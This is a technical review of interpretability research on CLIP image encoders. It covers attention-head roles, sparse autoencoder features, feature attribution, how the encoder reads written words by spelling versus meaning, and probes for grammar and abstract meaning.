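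With 60 descriptions per head and averages for everything else, the model scored 72.8% on ImageNet, compared with 75.3% for the full model. This is weaker evidence for the labels than it seems, because 60 different directions cover nearly all of a head's output, whatever their labels. The large model splits its 1,024-dimensional vectors among 16 heads per layer, so each head can pass on only 64 dimensions of information. ChatGPT's descriptions also did better than common words or random directions at every number of descriptions from 10 to 60, which is stronger evidence.

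Gandelsman and colleagues found causal evidence for their labels of attention heads in a test on Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. Models tend to classify these birds by their backgrounds. Ablating the heads labelled as dealing with location raised the large model's accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background from 47.7% to 72.9%. Ablating ten random heads raised it to 57.7% in the best of five attempts, so choosing heads by label probably accounts for more than half of the gain. In the largest model, ablating the location heads raised accuracy only from 37.2% to 43.3%.

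Many heads have no clear role. The researchers suggest that some may have no coherent function, that the pool of descriptions may lack the right ones, or that some heads make sense only in combination. Model size may also affect how clear the roles are. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) applied TextSpan to six CLIP models and used ChatGPT to name each head's role from a few hand-labelled examples. By its measure, the roles were less entangled in the two large models (0.34 and 0.36) than in the four base-size ones (0.44 to 0.54).

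### What neurons do through later heads

Neurons add almost nothing to the embedding directly, but they influence it through later attention heads. Gandelsman and colleagues call this influence the second-order effect. In a base-size CLIP transformer, it was largest for neurons in layers 8 to 10 of 12, just before the heads that contribute most of the embedding.

Simply ablating neurons also understates their role. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the activations of all the neurons in layer 9 with their averages, the model still scored 52.3% on ImageNet. When they instead removed only the neurons' second-order effect, the part that travels through later attention heads, accuracy fell to 29.6%. They attribute the difference to self-repair, in which later layers respond to changed activations and make up some of the loss. Those layers can't compensate when the second-order effect is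 subtracted from the final sum.

The second-order effect is also simpler to describe. A single direction accounts for 48.2% of its variation across images, compared with 11.0% for the full effect of ablation. For neuron *n*, the one-direction approximation is

$$\phi_n(I) \approx x_n(I)\, r_n + b_n, \qquad r_n \approx \sum_j \gamma_j\, t_j$$

The direction $r_n$ and the offset $b_n$ are the same for every image, and only the strength $x_n$ changes. Using this approximation for a whole layer hardly affected accuracy. The $t_j$ are text embeddings, and most of the weights $\gamma_j$ are zero.

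The weights can also be negative. One neuron's direction points towards lime garnishes, sweets in glass jars and melting popsicles, and away from lifeboat equipment. The researchers published the top four texts for each neuron, but needed 128 texts per neuron to approach the model's original accuracy. The four texts therefore describe each neuron only partially, and the neurons may be even more polysemantic than the lists suggest.

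When the researchers used these mixtures to make misleading pictures of dogs, CLIP mistook an average of 22.7% for deer, compared with 0.3% for pictures based on randomly chosen neurons. Success rates for the other four pairs of categories were 5% to 8%, so shared neurons create a real weakness but seldom determine the outcome.

### Sparse autoencoders

A common explanation for such mixtures is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose two neurons represent three concepts, with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Each neuron is involved in at least two concepts, so neither can be labeled with a single concept. But when only the first concept is present, the dot products of the activations with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative values to zero leaves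 only the first concept. If all three concepts are present, their directions cancel out, so the scheme works only when few concepts occur together.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. For a vector of activations *x*, it computes

$$a = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}(x-b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_k a_k d_k, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k |a_k|$$

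The first formula turns the activations into feature strengths $a_k$, using a function σ, such as a ReLU, that sets negative values to zero. The second rebuilds the activations from the dictionary directions $d_k$. Training minimises the loss $\mathcal{L}$, which is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features, with λ setting the balance between the two. A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the *K* strongest features.

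The scores in the previous section were for the best feature in each layer, and the averages are much lower. For CLIP's last layer, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* reports an average of 0.12 or 0.16, depending on the type of autoencoder, when the dictionary has as many features as the layer has units. Larger dictionaries averaged at most 0.23, compared with 0.01 for the original units. These scores are based on image similarity computed with DINOv2, a successor to DINO. When a CLIP model was used instead, the averages were 0.59 for features and 0.48 for the original units.

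The study also checked the score against human judgments. Seventy-one people compared a total of 1,000 pairs of image sets and chose the set that looked more focused on one thing. The majority agreed with the score 79% of the time. When the two scores differed by less than 0.1, agreement was 56%, barely better than chance. The score can separate a feature for koalas from an incoherent one, but it is unreliable when the scores are close.

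Allowing fewer active features per image can also make the features more focused, but it makes the reconstruction less accurate. With one active feature per image, the average score was 0.37 and the dictionary reproduced 31% of the variation in the activations. With 50, the average score fell to 0.07 and the dictionary reproduced 75%.

### Which features CLIP relies on

A feature may be easy to name and still make no difference to the output. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, therefore measured both what a feature responds to and how much it contributes. They estimated the contribution of feature *k* to the match *s* between an image and a text as

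$$R_k \approx a_k\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial a_k}$$

which is the feature's strength times the rate at which the match changes with it. A popular shortcut, the logit lens, just compares the feature's direction with the text embedding. It ignores how active the feature is, and also the change in length that raised the "red" score in the bus example. When the researchers removed features in order of importance, the estimate above identified influential features better than the logit lens did. In the two largest models, some very active features seemed to contribute nothing to the match, or even to weaken it.

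In a dictionary of 30,000 features for a large CLIP transformer, 17,455 were active often enough to analyse. An automatic labeller gave the features 5,363 different names. It gave fewer than 500 different names to the directions from principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main axes of variation. A layer of this size has at most 1,024 such directions, so much of the dictionary's greater variety comes from having more features. Most of the features scored low for clarity, a measure of how alike the images that activate a feature most are. Clearer features tended to be more active (correlation 0.75).

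The researchers then looked for features that contribute unexpectedly. They took images that match the name of an ImageNet category well but do not belong to it, and flagged any feature that contributed at least three standard deviations more than it does for images that do belong. Checking by hand, they found 232 problem cases in a base-size model. Compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat" caused 78, and words with several meanings caused 76. Misleading visual associations were involved in 57, and writing in the image in 21.

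Dreyer and colleagues also tested a feature by changing the images. They trained a classifier to detect melanoma from the embeddings of a CLIP model for skin images. Two of the most influential features responded to a red or pink tint, which the classifier treated as a sign that a lesion was harmless. Adding red to the images lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised it on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. After they retrained the classifier with random variation along the tint's direction, adding red lowered accuracy on melanomas by only 5 percentage points, instead of 21. This is strong evidence for a feature because the test did not depend on the dictionary used to find it.

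An accurate name for a feature doesn't specify what evidence the feature uses. A "dog" feature could respond to a whole dog or only to fur. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, call this a feature's information scope. They took two crops of the same photograph, offset by one patch, so that most patches appear in both with identical pixels. They then measured how far each feature's activity moved relative to the image content; if a feature responds only to fur, its activity should stay on the same fur in both crops.

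In a large CLIP model, 27,887 features mostly stayed in place and 4,881 moved around. The features that moved are most active on outlier patches, which are often in plain background and whose vectors grow unusually long and carry information about the whole image. A heatmap can therefore highlight empty sky for a feature that depends on the entire scene.

Ro and colleagues removed each group of features separately and retrained simple classifiers on the rest. Removing the local features lowered the large model's score for dividing an image into labelled regions from 26.7 to 13.9, while removing the global ones lowered it only to 26.4. The local group is almost six times as large, which could explain part of the difference. In a version of the model that takes higher-resolution images, removing the local features improved ImageNet accuracy from 80.7% to 82.9%. Global features can thus be enough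 to name the main object, even though they are of little use for locating it.

### Does a dictionary find units or impose them?

A sparse autoencoder will produce sparse features whether or not the model has any natural units, because it is trained to produce them. The features also depend on the researcher's choices. The number of active features affects how focused they are, and a larger dictionary can improve the best feature while making the average feature worse.

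The method also affects whether features appear to be multimodal, here meaning they respond to both images and captions. Although CLIP places both in one space, *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) reports that standard autoencoders tend to learn separate features for images and captions, so photographs of dogs and captions about dogs may activate different features. The paper proposes a design that encourages an image and its caption to share features.

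*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) found the same separation with standard autoencoders on CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2, another encoder trained with text. It found more shared features with matching pursuit, a method that selects one feature at a time and subtracts it before choosing the next. The number of multimodal features found therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the model. The separation might still reflect a real property of the model, since CLIP's image and caption embeddings tend to occupy different regions of the shared space.

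Autoencoders also differ in the data they are trained on. *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment* (2025) trained one autoencoder on the outputs of both encoders to study which features belong to one modality and which to both. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared autoencoders trained on only images or only text. Each worked best on the kind of data it was trained on, but the text-trained ones transferred better to images than the image-trained ones did to text.

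Other evidence suggests that dictionaries find real structure. In one type of autoencoder with the same width as the original layer, about 90% of features were more focused than the original units, so the improvement does not come only from having more features to choose from. The division into local and global features also appeared in DINOv2, SigLIP 2 and DeiT III, a transformer trained on category labels. Because these models were trained so differently, the division probably has some basis in the models themselves, although all the dictionaries came from the same type of autoencoder.

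Interventions provide further support. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* inserted a dictionary into LLaVA, a chatbot that receives images through CLIP's encoder. The researchers gave it a blank white image, asked for a love poem, and raised a feature for pencils. As they raised it further, the poem became about pencils. They repeated the test with 1,000 features, asking for a one-word description of the white image. The average similarity between the word and the feature's top images rose from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, random pairs of images and category names scored 0.185, and correct pairs scored 0.283.

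This shows that the language model can use these directions, but not that each one is a separate unit in CLIP. Two directions for "pencil" and "pen" might steer the language model as well as a single direction for "writing tool". A more direct test would train many dictionaries on the same model from different random starting points and keep only the features that recur.

Dictionaries also lose some of the information in the activations. *Sparse CLIP* tested a published autoencoder and found that replacing the original activations with its reconstruction lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on general image classification and 1.6 points on finer distinctions. The loss is small, but no feature represents the missing information, so it has no name.

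### Building the units into CLIP

CLIP's ordinary training gives no reason to expect the individual coordinates of its embedding to be meaningful. The loss depends only on dot products between image and text embeddings. Rotating both by the same matrix $Q$ changes the coordinates but leaves every dot product the same, since $(Qu)\cdot(Qv) = u\cdot v$. This helps explain why the original coordinates look so incoherent.

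*Sparse CLIP* removes most of this freedom by applying a ReLU to the final embedding, which prevents negative coordinates, and by increasing the number of coordinates from 768 to 55,296. A rotation would usually create negative values, so the axes can no longer be rotated freely. Although the loss has no penalty for active features, fewer than 1% of the coordinates were active at the end of training.

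The sparse model averaged 75.6% across six classification tests, against 75.1% for an ordinary CLIP trained for comparison. It was slightly worse on ImageNet (77.1% against 78.0%) and worse at finding the right image for a caption (43.7% against 45.5%). Its larger final layer adds 14% to the image encoder's parameters, so the gains may not come from sparsity. The sparse model's features also scored higher for clarity than those of two published autoencoders (0.55 against 0.52), but the autoencoders were made for other CLIP models, so the training method may not explain the difference.

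Most of the sparse model's features respond to both images and captions, which makes them easy to name. The researchers passed 98,619 words through the text encoder and labelled each feature with the words that activated it most. For most features, these words fitted the images that activated the feature most. One feature responds only to David Beckham, while another responds to both dog roses and rose hips.

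The researchers also followed the features through training. Most already responded to both images and text after 1% of training, but their subjects could still change completely. The Beckham feature first responded to goatees, then to the actor Ryan Gosling. Another narrowed from footballers in general to Lionel Messi. An ordinary CLIP model may not have the same features, because the sparse model learned under different constraints.

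## Does the encoder read words by spelling or by meaning?

Reading involves both recognising a string of letters and knowing what it refers to. Someone who has learned the Greek alphabet but no Greek can do only the first. CLIP's Spider-Man neuron responds to the word "spider" as well as to pictures of the hero, which suggests that CLIP can do the second to some extent, but a few neurons cannot show how well the whole encoder links words to things. Broader tests suggest that the encoder can do both but is much better at recognising spelling.

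### Matching written words to photographs

Ordinary zero-shot classification doesn't test whether the image encoder links a written word to photographs of what it names, because CLIP receives the labels as text. In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) left out the text encoder. They rendered each category name on a white background, ran these images through the image encoder, and assigned each photograph to the category whose rendered name had the closest embedding.

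This gave the right category for 15.58% of photographs in Places365, which covers 365 kinds of scene, and for 10.58% in ImageNet, compared with 0.27% and 0.1% for random guessing. When the same labels went through the text encoder instead, accuracy was 37.25% and 56.72%. The image encoder therefore links written words to what they name, but weakly.

A separate test of letter recognition used images of nonsense strings, each made of three to eight random letters. CLIP had to match each image to the correct text from 20,000 candidates. It succeeded for 62% of the nonsense strings and 76% of real words. Most of the nonsense strings were probably not in its training data, so it must be able to recognise letters in new combinations. Real words may have scored higher because of their meaning or because their letter sequences are more familiar.

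The photograph test probably understates the link between words and objects. CLIP is trained to compare images with captions, never with other images, and an image of black type differs from a photograph in many ways unrelated to the word. Gjølbye and colleagues removed much of this difference by comparing averaged directions for written words with those for photographs. Of 200 ImageNet category names, 85.5% had the right category among CLIP's ten closest out of 1,000, and at least half had it as the closest. Although this test is easier, because it uses averages, accepts any of the top ten, and includes only clear, single-word names, it shows that the link is much more consistent than a comparison of individual images suggests.

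### Separating spelling from visual content

Materzyńska and colleagues then tried to split the embedding into one part that holds spelling and another that holds visual content. They trained a matrix *W* that turns CLIP's 512-number embedding into a shorter one. The training data combined photographs, their labels, strings rendered as images, the same strings as text, and copies of the photographs with the strings printed on them. Half of the strings were nonsense.

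Some pairs of these items share visual content, such as a photograph and its label, or a photograph and its copy with a word added. Other pairs share a string, such as a rendered word and the same word as text. Each pair has a contrastive loss like CLIP's own, computed on the projected embeddings. In outline, the two projections minimise

$$L_{\text{spell}} = L_{\text{written}} - L_{\text{visual}} + \gamma\,\lVert I - WW^{\top}\rVert$$

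$$L_{\text{forget}} = L_{\text{visual}} - L_{\text{written}} + \gamma\,\lVert I - WW^{\top}\rVert$$

"Learn to spell" brings together items that share a string and pushes apart items that share only visual content, while "forget to spell" does the reverse. The last term keeps the rows of *W* close to perpendicular and close to length one, so the projection can select directions from CLIP's embedding but can stretch or distort them only slightly. Without this term, the "forget to spell" projection's accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell from 50.4% to 12.9%.

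The researchers varied the new embedding from 32 to 512 dimensions to find out how many it takes to represent spelling. Retrieval of nonsense strings was best at 64 and declined steadily on either side. At 512, the orthogonal matrix can only rotate the embedding, so retrieval was nearly the same as with the original CLIP. The final spelling projection has 64 dimensions, and the one that discards spelling has 256.

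| Test (% correct) | Original CLIP | Learn to spell | Forget to spell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph to its label | 56.7 | 0.2 | 50.4 |
| Rendered real word to the same word as text | 76.3 | 91.9 | 1.4 |
| Rendered nonsense string to the same string as text | 61.9 | 88.2 | 0.1 |
| Photograph with a real word added to the original photograph | 90.0 | 1.2 | 97.8 |
| Photograph with a real word added to a plain image of that word | 98.9 | 99.6 | 9.1 |

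The spelling projection lost nearly all information about objects and became better at reading, especially nonsense text. The full embedding must have contained most of the letter information, but its other directions interfered with matching. The second projection kept most of CLIP's ability to recognise objects and lost most of its ability to read, so the researchers used it as a defence against misleading text.

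The separation also appears without the subtracted losses, which penalise each projection for keeping the wrong kind of information. When the team trained a spelling projection on only a loss for matching written words, accuracy on photographs still fell to 1.0%. The directions most useful for spelling therefore hold little information about objects.

The reverse separation is less complete. Without a penalty for keeping text, the "forget to spell" projection still matched 8.5% of real words but only 0.5% of nonsense strings, compared with about 0.005% by guessing. Some of the remaining information may therefore be about the words' meanings, although real words could also match more often because their spelling is familiar.

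The researchers also used the projections to guide an image generator, which adjusts a picture until its embedding matches that of a given word. With ordinary CLIP, the generator sometimes drew both the object and its name, such as peas with the letters of "peas". A text-recognition program found all or part of the target word more often in images made with the spelling projection. The rate was 25 percentage points higher than with ordinary CLIP and 55 points higher than with "forget to spell". Images made with "forget to spell" still contained texture that resembled writing.

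These results distinguish written text from visible objects, but they don't show whether the encoder places "petrol" closer to "gasoline" than to "patrol". Testing that requires comparing written words with each other.

### Which written words are close together

Goh and colleagues made such a comparison by using CLIP's image encoder to produce word embeddings. They rendered words as images, recorded the neurons' activations, and subtracted the average over 10,000 English words. Words with related meanings tended to be close together. The nearest neighbours of "Jesus" included "Christ", "God" and "Bible".

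Spelling also affected which words were neighbours. The neighbours of "France" included "French" and "Paris", but also "Francis" and "Pairs". Those of "xbox" included "Nintendo" and "PlayStation", but also "Box" and "Lightbox". An older set of embeddings learned from text alone placed "France" next to other countries, such as Austria and Belgium.

Text embeddings are also known for arithmetic such as subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" to get a vector close to "queen". Goh and colleagues report that this works in some cases with rendered words if they first mask neurons that respond to spelling. A successful sum is weak evidence that the encoder represents the relation itself, because "queen" may already be close to "king". Gjølbye and colleagues found this problem with countries and capitals in the two largest DINOv3 models. Adding the typical offset from country to capital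 found the right capital no more often than starting from the country alone.

Their main experiment compares spelling and meaning more systematically. For each rendered word, they checked whether a chosen partner was among its ten nearest neighbours in a vocabulary of 1,561 items. This would happen by chance 0.6% of the time.

| Partner (% found) | Example | CLIP | SigLIP 2 | Text encoder (Qwen3-8B) | Untrained vision transformer |
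|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word one letter away | torch, touch | 85 | 95 | 24 | 33 |
| Plural or base form | road, roads | 99 | 100 | 87 | 5 |
| Capital city | germany, berlin | 55 | 18 | 97 | 2 |
| Synonym | torch, flashlight | 20 | 6 | 74 | 1 |

The text encoder received the words as text, so its scores show what a model with a good grasp of word meaning can achieve. CLIP found words that look alike far more often than synonyms, and its nearest neighbour for "petrol" was "patrol". An untrained network found a third of the words that differ by one letter, so part of CLIP's score on those comes from visual overlap alone. But it found almost no capitals or synonyms, so CLIP must have learned those links.

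CLIP scores better on capitals than on synonyms, which suggests that its representation of meaning depends heavily on association. Germany and Berlin are likely to appear in the same captions or on the same maps, whereas a writer usually picks either "torch" or "flashlight". This fits the view that CLIP's neurons are topic detectors.

### Languages and scripts

OpenAI filtered CLIP's training data to English, but some of its neurons respond to words in other languages. Goh and colleagues describe a "positivity" neuron that responds to "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", and also to "Congratulations" and the Indonesian "Selamat". These words share few letters, so similar spelling can't explain the response.

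The team found no case in which CLIP linked a word in a non-Latin script to its meaning. CLIP could recognise scripts such as Arabic, Chinese and Japanese, and text in them activated the neurons for the matching geographic regions.

The researchers suggest two possible reasons. The filter may have let through more text in other Latin-script languages, or a model that already knows an alphabet may need fewer examples to learn another language written in it. Training on equal amounts of text in a new Latin-script language and a new non-Latin one could help distinguish between these explanations. The finding applies only to the original CLIP models, and training on captions in many languages could change it.

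### Does word form dominate?

*Language-biased image classification* (Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues, 2022) tested CLIP with a method from psychology. People are slower to categorise a picture when the wrong word is printed on it, and slower still when the word and the picture are close in meaning. Psychologists commonly explain this by assuming that written words and pictures activate the same representations of meaning.

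The researchers printed 150 words, one at a time, on each of 274 pictures, making 41,100 images. Twelve of the words named broad categories, such as "animal", and 138 named specific ones, such as "dog". CLIP then classified each image using either the broad or the specific labels.

Adding a printed word to the image changed CLIP's answer for 93% of images with broad labels and 74% with specific ones when that word was among the possible labels. The label has the same spelling as the printed word, so CLIP could match them without knowing what the word means. A Stroop test, which prints colour names in ink of another colour, has the same ambiguity. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) found that CLIP's image embedding was closer to the written colour than to the ink colour in 87 of 90 such images.

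Adding a printed word also changed CLIP's answer when the word was not among the labels. A broad word changed 41% of specific answers, and a specific word changed 28% of broad ones. Some of the new answers were related to the added word, which suggests that the word's meaning had some influence.

Lemesle and colleagues nevertheless concluded that CLIP's image encoder does not represent written words and pictures in a shared way. They reasoned that if it did, a word close in meaning to the picture would change CLIP's answer more often. They used text embeddings to measure how similar each printed word was to CLIP's original answer, and found about the same similarity whether or not the answer had changed. Similarity in spelling made no difference either.

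This result is weaker evidence than it appears, because a shared representation could produce it too. Suppose that an image's embedding is simply the sum of a picture concept with strength β and a word concept with strength α, and that the two concepts have cosine similarity *s*. If the labels lie along the same concept directions, the word's label beats the picture's label by

$$(\alpha + \beta s) - (\beta + \alpha s) = (\alpha-\beta)(1-s)$$

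Unless the concepts are identical, the winner depends only on whether α is larger than β. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the word wins by 0.18 when *s* is 0.1, but by only 0.04 when the concepts are closer and *s* is 0.8. People's response times may be more like this margin than like the final answer, so the margin would be a better measure for comparing CLIP with people.

The second part of the study avoids this problem. The researchers measured how similar CLIP's embeddings of 156 pictures were to one another, before and after adding the same word to every picture. If the written word "animal" shared a representation with pictures of animals, it should affect those pictures differently from the rest. Instead, the embeddings all became more similar, the original groups remained visible, and "person" had much the same effect as "animal". This is better evidence that word form dominates, but the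 researchers judged it from the overall pattern of similarities, where a link as weak as the one in the photograph-matching test could be hard to see.

Wang and Ma (2025), in *Textural or Textual*, also doubt that CLIP-like models mainly use the meaning of written words. They built a dataset of synonyms, which share a meaning but look different, and paronyms, which look similar but differ in meaning. They tracked both kinds of pairs through the layers and estimated each layer's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions needed to describe how its activations vary.

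In later layers, the intrinsic dimension fell and accuracy on meaning rose. Wang and Ma attribute most of this improvement to better separation of similar spellings, rather than to the model discarding details of appearance and keeping meaning. A model that stops confusing "petrol" with "patrol" will make fewer mistakes about meaning, even if it hasn't learned that petrol and gasoline are the same thing. Clear differences in meaning appeared only in the final block of layers. Wang and Ma also found that fine-tuning this block made the model more resistant to misleading text.

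Other work supports the idea that meaning appears late. In CLIP, Gjølbye and colleagues could retrieve capitals only at the last two depths they measured. In *Reading Between the Layers*, Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026) found that CLIP's deepest layers match a picture of a horse better with the written word "horse" than with "house", which spelling alone would not explain. The final layers supply most of the embedding directly, so meaning that appears late can still affect CLIP's answers.

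The strongest evidence that the encoder reads words by meaning comes from whole sentences. *Emergence of Text Semantics in CLIP Image Encoders* rendered sentences in a dozen fonts and trained linear probes to tell positive sentences from negative ones. On one dataset, a probe trained on the plain font Roboto had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy, with chance at 0.5) of 0.78 on that font and 0.77 on Times New Roman. It scored lower on some handwriting-style fonts, down to 0.57.

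As a control, the researchers replaced every letter with the one nine places later in the alphabet, so that "good" became "pxxm". This keeps the pattern of repeated words, so a probe could still learn that "pxxm" marks a positive sentence. Probes trained on these sentences scored only 0.61, and jumbling the letters instead gave 0.57. The probes for normal sentences therefore seem to rely on something that CLIP had already learned about English words. However, CLIP reads nonsense strings less accurately than real words, which could account for some of the drop. The probes for normal sentences could also succeed by detecting individual words such as "awful" rather than the meaning of the whole sentence.

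Vennam and colleagues also tested whether CLIP and Llama 3, a language model, treat the same captions as similar. Agreement with Llama 3 was 0.19 for CLIP's image encoder when the captions were rendered in Roboto, and 0.23 for CLIP's text encoder. The image encoder's agreement fell to about 0.05 for the letter-substituted and jumbled versions. By this measure, the image encoder captures nearly as much about the relations between captions as the text encoder does, although both agree only modestly with Llama 3.

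These studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Probes and averaged directions can detect weak information about meaning, while a classification test mostly shows which information is strongest. CLIP can therefore encode a word's meaning even though spelling has more influence on its answers.

### How reading develops during training

The two abilities also appear at different times during training. Park, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*, trained base-size CLIP transformers for 256 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion samples, saving 32 checkpoints from each run. They tested the checkpoints on 3,000 sets, each with a caption, a picture of the scene, and an image of the written caption.

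The models' zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rose steadily from the start. Their ability to match an image of a written caption to the same caption as text stayed low until around 200 million samples, then rose abruptly, whatever the length of the run. At about the same point, the image of the caption began to match the text better than the picture of the scene did. The training data contained many images with captions printed in them, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to explain the delay.

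The researchers also tested 114 public models with a range of designs and training sets. Models with less than about 40% accuracy on ImageNet could barely read, and reading ability rose sharply above that level. Park and colleagues suggest that during contrastive training, models learn the general content of pictures first and letters later. The comparison shows a consistent order, but it doesn't show that a model must learn objects before it can learn to read.

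The change may also be less abrupt than it looks, because the test counts only exact matches. A caption that climbs from 500th place to second still scores zero, so a gradual improvement can produce a sudden jump in the score.

The ability to match a written caption with a picture of the scene developed later and more slowly than the ability to match it with its text. After more than a billion samples, the base-size model matched over 70% of captions with their text but only about 10% with their pictures. A larger model trained on the same number of samples matched about 20% with pictures. Park and colleagues think the 70% score may partly reflect simple pattern matching, such as spotting one distinctive word. They attribute the slower progress with pictures to CLIP's training, which never directly compares two images. The image encoder can learn to place the written word "dog" near a photograph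 of a dog only indirectly, by matching both with similar captions.

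## Do image encoders represent grammar and abstract meaning?

CLIP is trained to match pictures with captions. Knowing what the word "horse" refers to helps with this much more than knowing how the word behaves in a sentence, because a photograph looks the same whether its caption is "a horse jumps a fence" or "a horse's jump over a fence". So there is less reason to expect units for grammar in CLIP than units for people or places.

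In the early work, the closest thing to a grammatical unit is a neuron that responds to "-ing", a common English verb ending. Goh and colleagues found that its activation roughly follows Levenshtein distance, the number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. "King" is one edit from "ing" and "running" is four, so a neuron that followed the distance exactly would respond more to the noun than to the verb. The neuron does generalise across text size and rotation. Goh and colleagues suspect that the few neurons of this type help CLIP represent words it can't fully read, much as a child spells out an unfamiliar word.

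The evidence for grammatical neurons is stronger in language models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a neuron that responds to plural nouns across languages. In a phrase such as "the keys near the cabinet", neurons in the middle layers encode whether "keys" is singular or plural, and neurons in very late layers encode whether the upcoming verb should be singular or plural. The plural-noun neuron responds to words that may share only their grammar, and it is part of a circuit that helps determine the verb.

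### Probes for spelling, grammar and meaning

Karki and colleagues looked for grammatical information anywhere in a layer of an image encoder, not just in single neurons. They compared a CLIP, a DINO and an MAE model, each with about a billion parameters and, they say, trained on the same data. They rendered words as images in varied fonts, sizes and layouts, ran the images through the frozen encoders, and trained linear probes on the activations at every layer.

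| Property | What the probe had to decide | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | Whether the word contains a given letter | 200 words for each of 26 letters |
| Length | 3–5, 6–8, 9–11 or 12–14 letters | 300 words per group |
| Part of speech, isolated | Noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Up to 200 words per class |
| Part of speech, in context | The same choice for a circled word in a five-word phrase | Up to 500 phrases per class |
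| Semantic category | One of ten, such as animal, furniture or tool | Up to 50 words per category |
| Concreteness | Concrete or abstract | 500 words of each kind |

For the isolated words, the researchers kept only those that belong to one word class at least 98% of the time. For the phrases, they used words that can belong to several classes, such as "walk". For concreteness, they used human ratings from 1 to 5, counted words rated 2 or below as abstract and 3 or above as concrete, and dropped the rest.

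Because the tasks have different numbers of possible answers, the researchers converted accuracy into a common score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{100\% - \text{chance}}$$

A probe that is right 70% of the time on four classes, where chance is 25%, scores (70 − 25)/(100 − 25) = 0.60. The same accuracy on two classes, where chance is 50%, would score 0.40.

Longer words take up more space, so a probe could also judge length from the width of the printed word, without any information about its letters. To measure this effect, the researchers replaced each word with a blank rectangle of the same width, trained probes on those images, and subtracted the rectangles' score from the words' score. They did the same for concreteness, since abstract words tend to be longer, and also gave the abstract and concrete groups the same distribution of word lengths. They also trained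 probes on shuffled labels. These stayed near chance, so the probes were not just memorising arbitrary answers.

Neither control rules out spelling as a cue in the part-of-speech test. Many English adverbs end in "-ly" and many adjectives in "-ous" or "-ful", so a probe could do well by detecting endings. The phrases make this harder, because the same word can appear as a noun in one and a verb in another, but an ending such as "-ed" may still reveal a verb. The researchers also split the phrases into training and test sets at random, so a probe could learn that a word is usually a noun and apply this to new phrases that contain it.

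In CLIP, information about a word's letters and length appears early. Information about part of speech peaks around the middle of the network, and semantic category and concreteness become clear only about nine-tenths of the way through. The 1B DINO and MAE also contain plenty of information about letters and length, but little about part of speech and almost none about meaning. This is some evidence against the idea that CLIP's grammar score comes only from word endings, because if it did, other encoders that represent letters well should also have scored well on grammar. The evidence isn't conclusive, because detecting that a word contains an "l" and a "y" is easier than detecting that it ends in "-ly".

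The midway peak may apply only to isolated words. For words in phrases, CLIP's part-of-speech signal grows stronger in the deeper layers. The difference may arise because the middle layers hold information about word endings that later layers discard, while working out a word's role from its neighbours takes more processing. The study doesn't test this explanation.

The concreteness result is modest evidence that CLIP represents abstract meaning. It shows that CLIP separates words like "truth" from words like "table", but CLIP could do this without representing what truth is. Abstract nouns also share endings such as "-ness" and "-ity", and neither the rectangles nor the matched lengths control for this.

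*MIEB* (Xiao, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tested whole sentences by rendering pairs of them as images and comparing the similarity of their embeddings with human ratings of how close they are in meaning. EVA-CLIP, a large CLIP-style model, scored 72, where 100 means that the embeddings and the human ratings rank the pairs identically. Two self-supervised encoders, DINOv2 and MoCo-v3, scored 13 and 14. EVA-CLIP captures much of what the sentences are about, but it could do this without using grammar, because sentences with similar meanings usually share many words.

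### From written words to pictures

The CLIP layers in which meaning becomes clear also connect words with pictures. Karki and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise 143 kinds of object from photographs and tested it on images of the objects' written names, and also did the reverse. In CLIP, recognition of photographs improved steeply from about 0.4 of the network's depth and recognition of written words from about 0.6, but transfer between the two rose noticeably only after 0.9. The 1B DINO and MAE did well on each task separately by 0.6 to 0.7 of their depth, but transfer stayed near chance in every layer.

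Karki and colleagues suggest that the link between words and pictures depends on the encoder first learning to recognise each. The order of the layers fits this, but it also fits a simpler explanation. CLIP's loss compares only the final embedding with the caption, so it does not directly train the earlier layers to represent a horse and the word "horse" in the same way.

The researchers also checked whether the link depends on more than the look of the word. They chose 90 object names and paired each with an unrelated word one letter away, such as "horse" with "house" or "goose" with "noose". For each photograph they computed

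$$\Delta = \cos(\text{photo},\ \text{correct word}) - \cos(\text{photo},\ \text{lookalike})$$

where both words are rendered as images. In the early and middle layers of all three encoders, the two similarities are about equal. In CLIP's deepest layers both fall, but the lookalike's falls further, so the correct word comes out ahead. In the 1B DINO and MAE they fall together.

Karki and colleagues also wanted the test to rule out the possibility that CLIP links the word "horse" with the animal only because the two occur together in the training data. The test can't rule this out, because "horse" occurs with horses far more often than "house" does.

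Three retrieval tests covered number, size and direction, which require more than the name of an object. The researchers composed scenes from cut-out pictures of 20 fruits and matched them with rendered descriptions such as "3 apples", "tiny orange" or "apple right of banana". CLIP did best on number, then size, and was much weaker on direction. Its scores were low but well above chance in the deepest layers, while the 1B DINO and MAE models stayed near chance.

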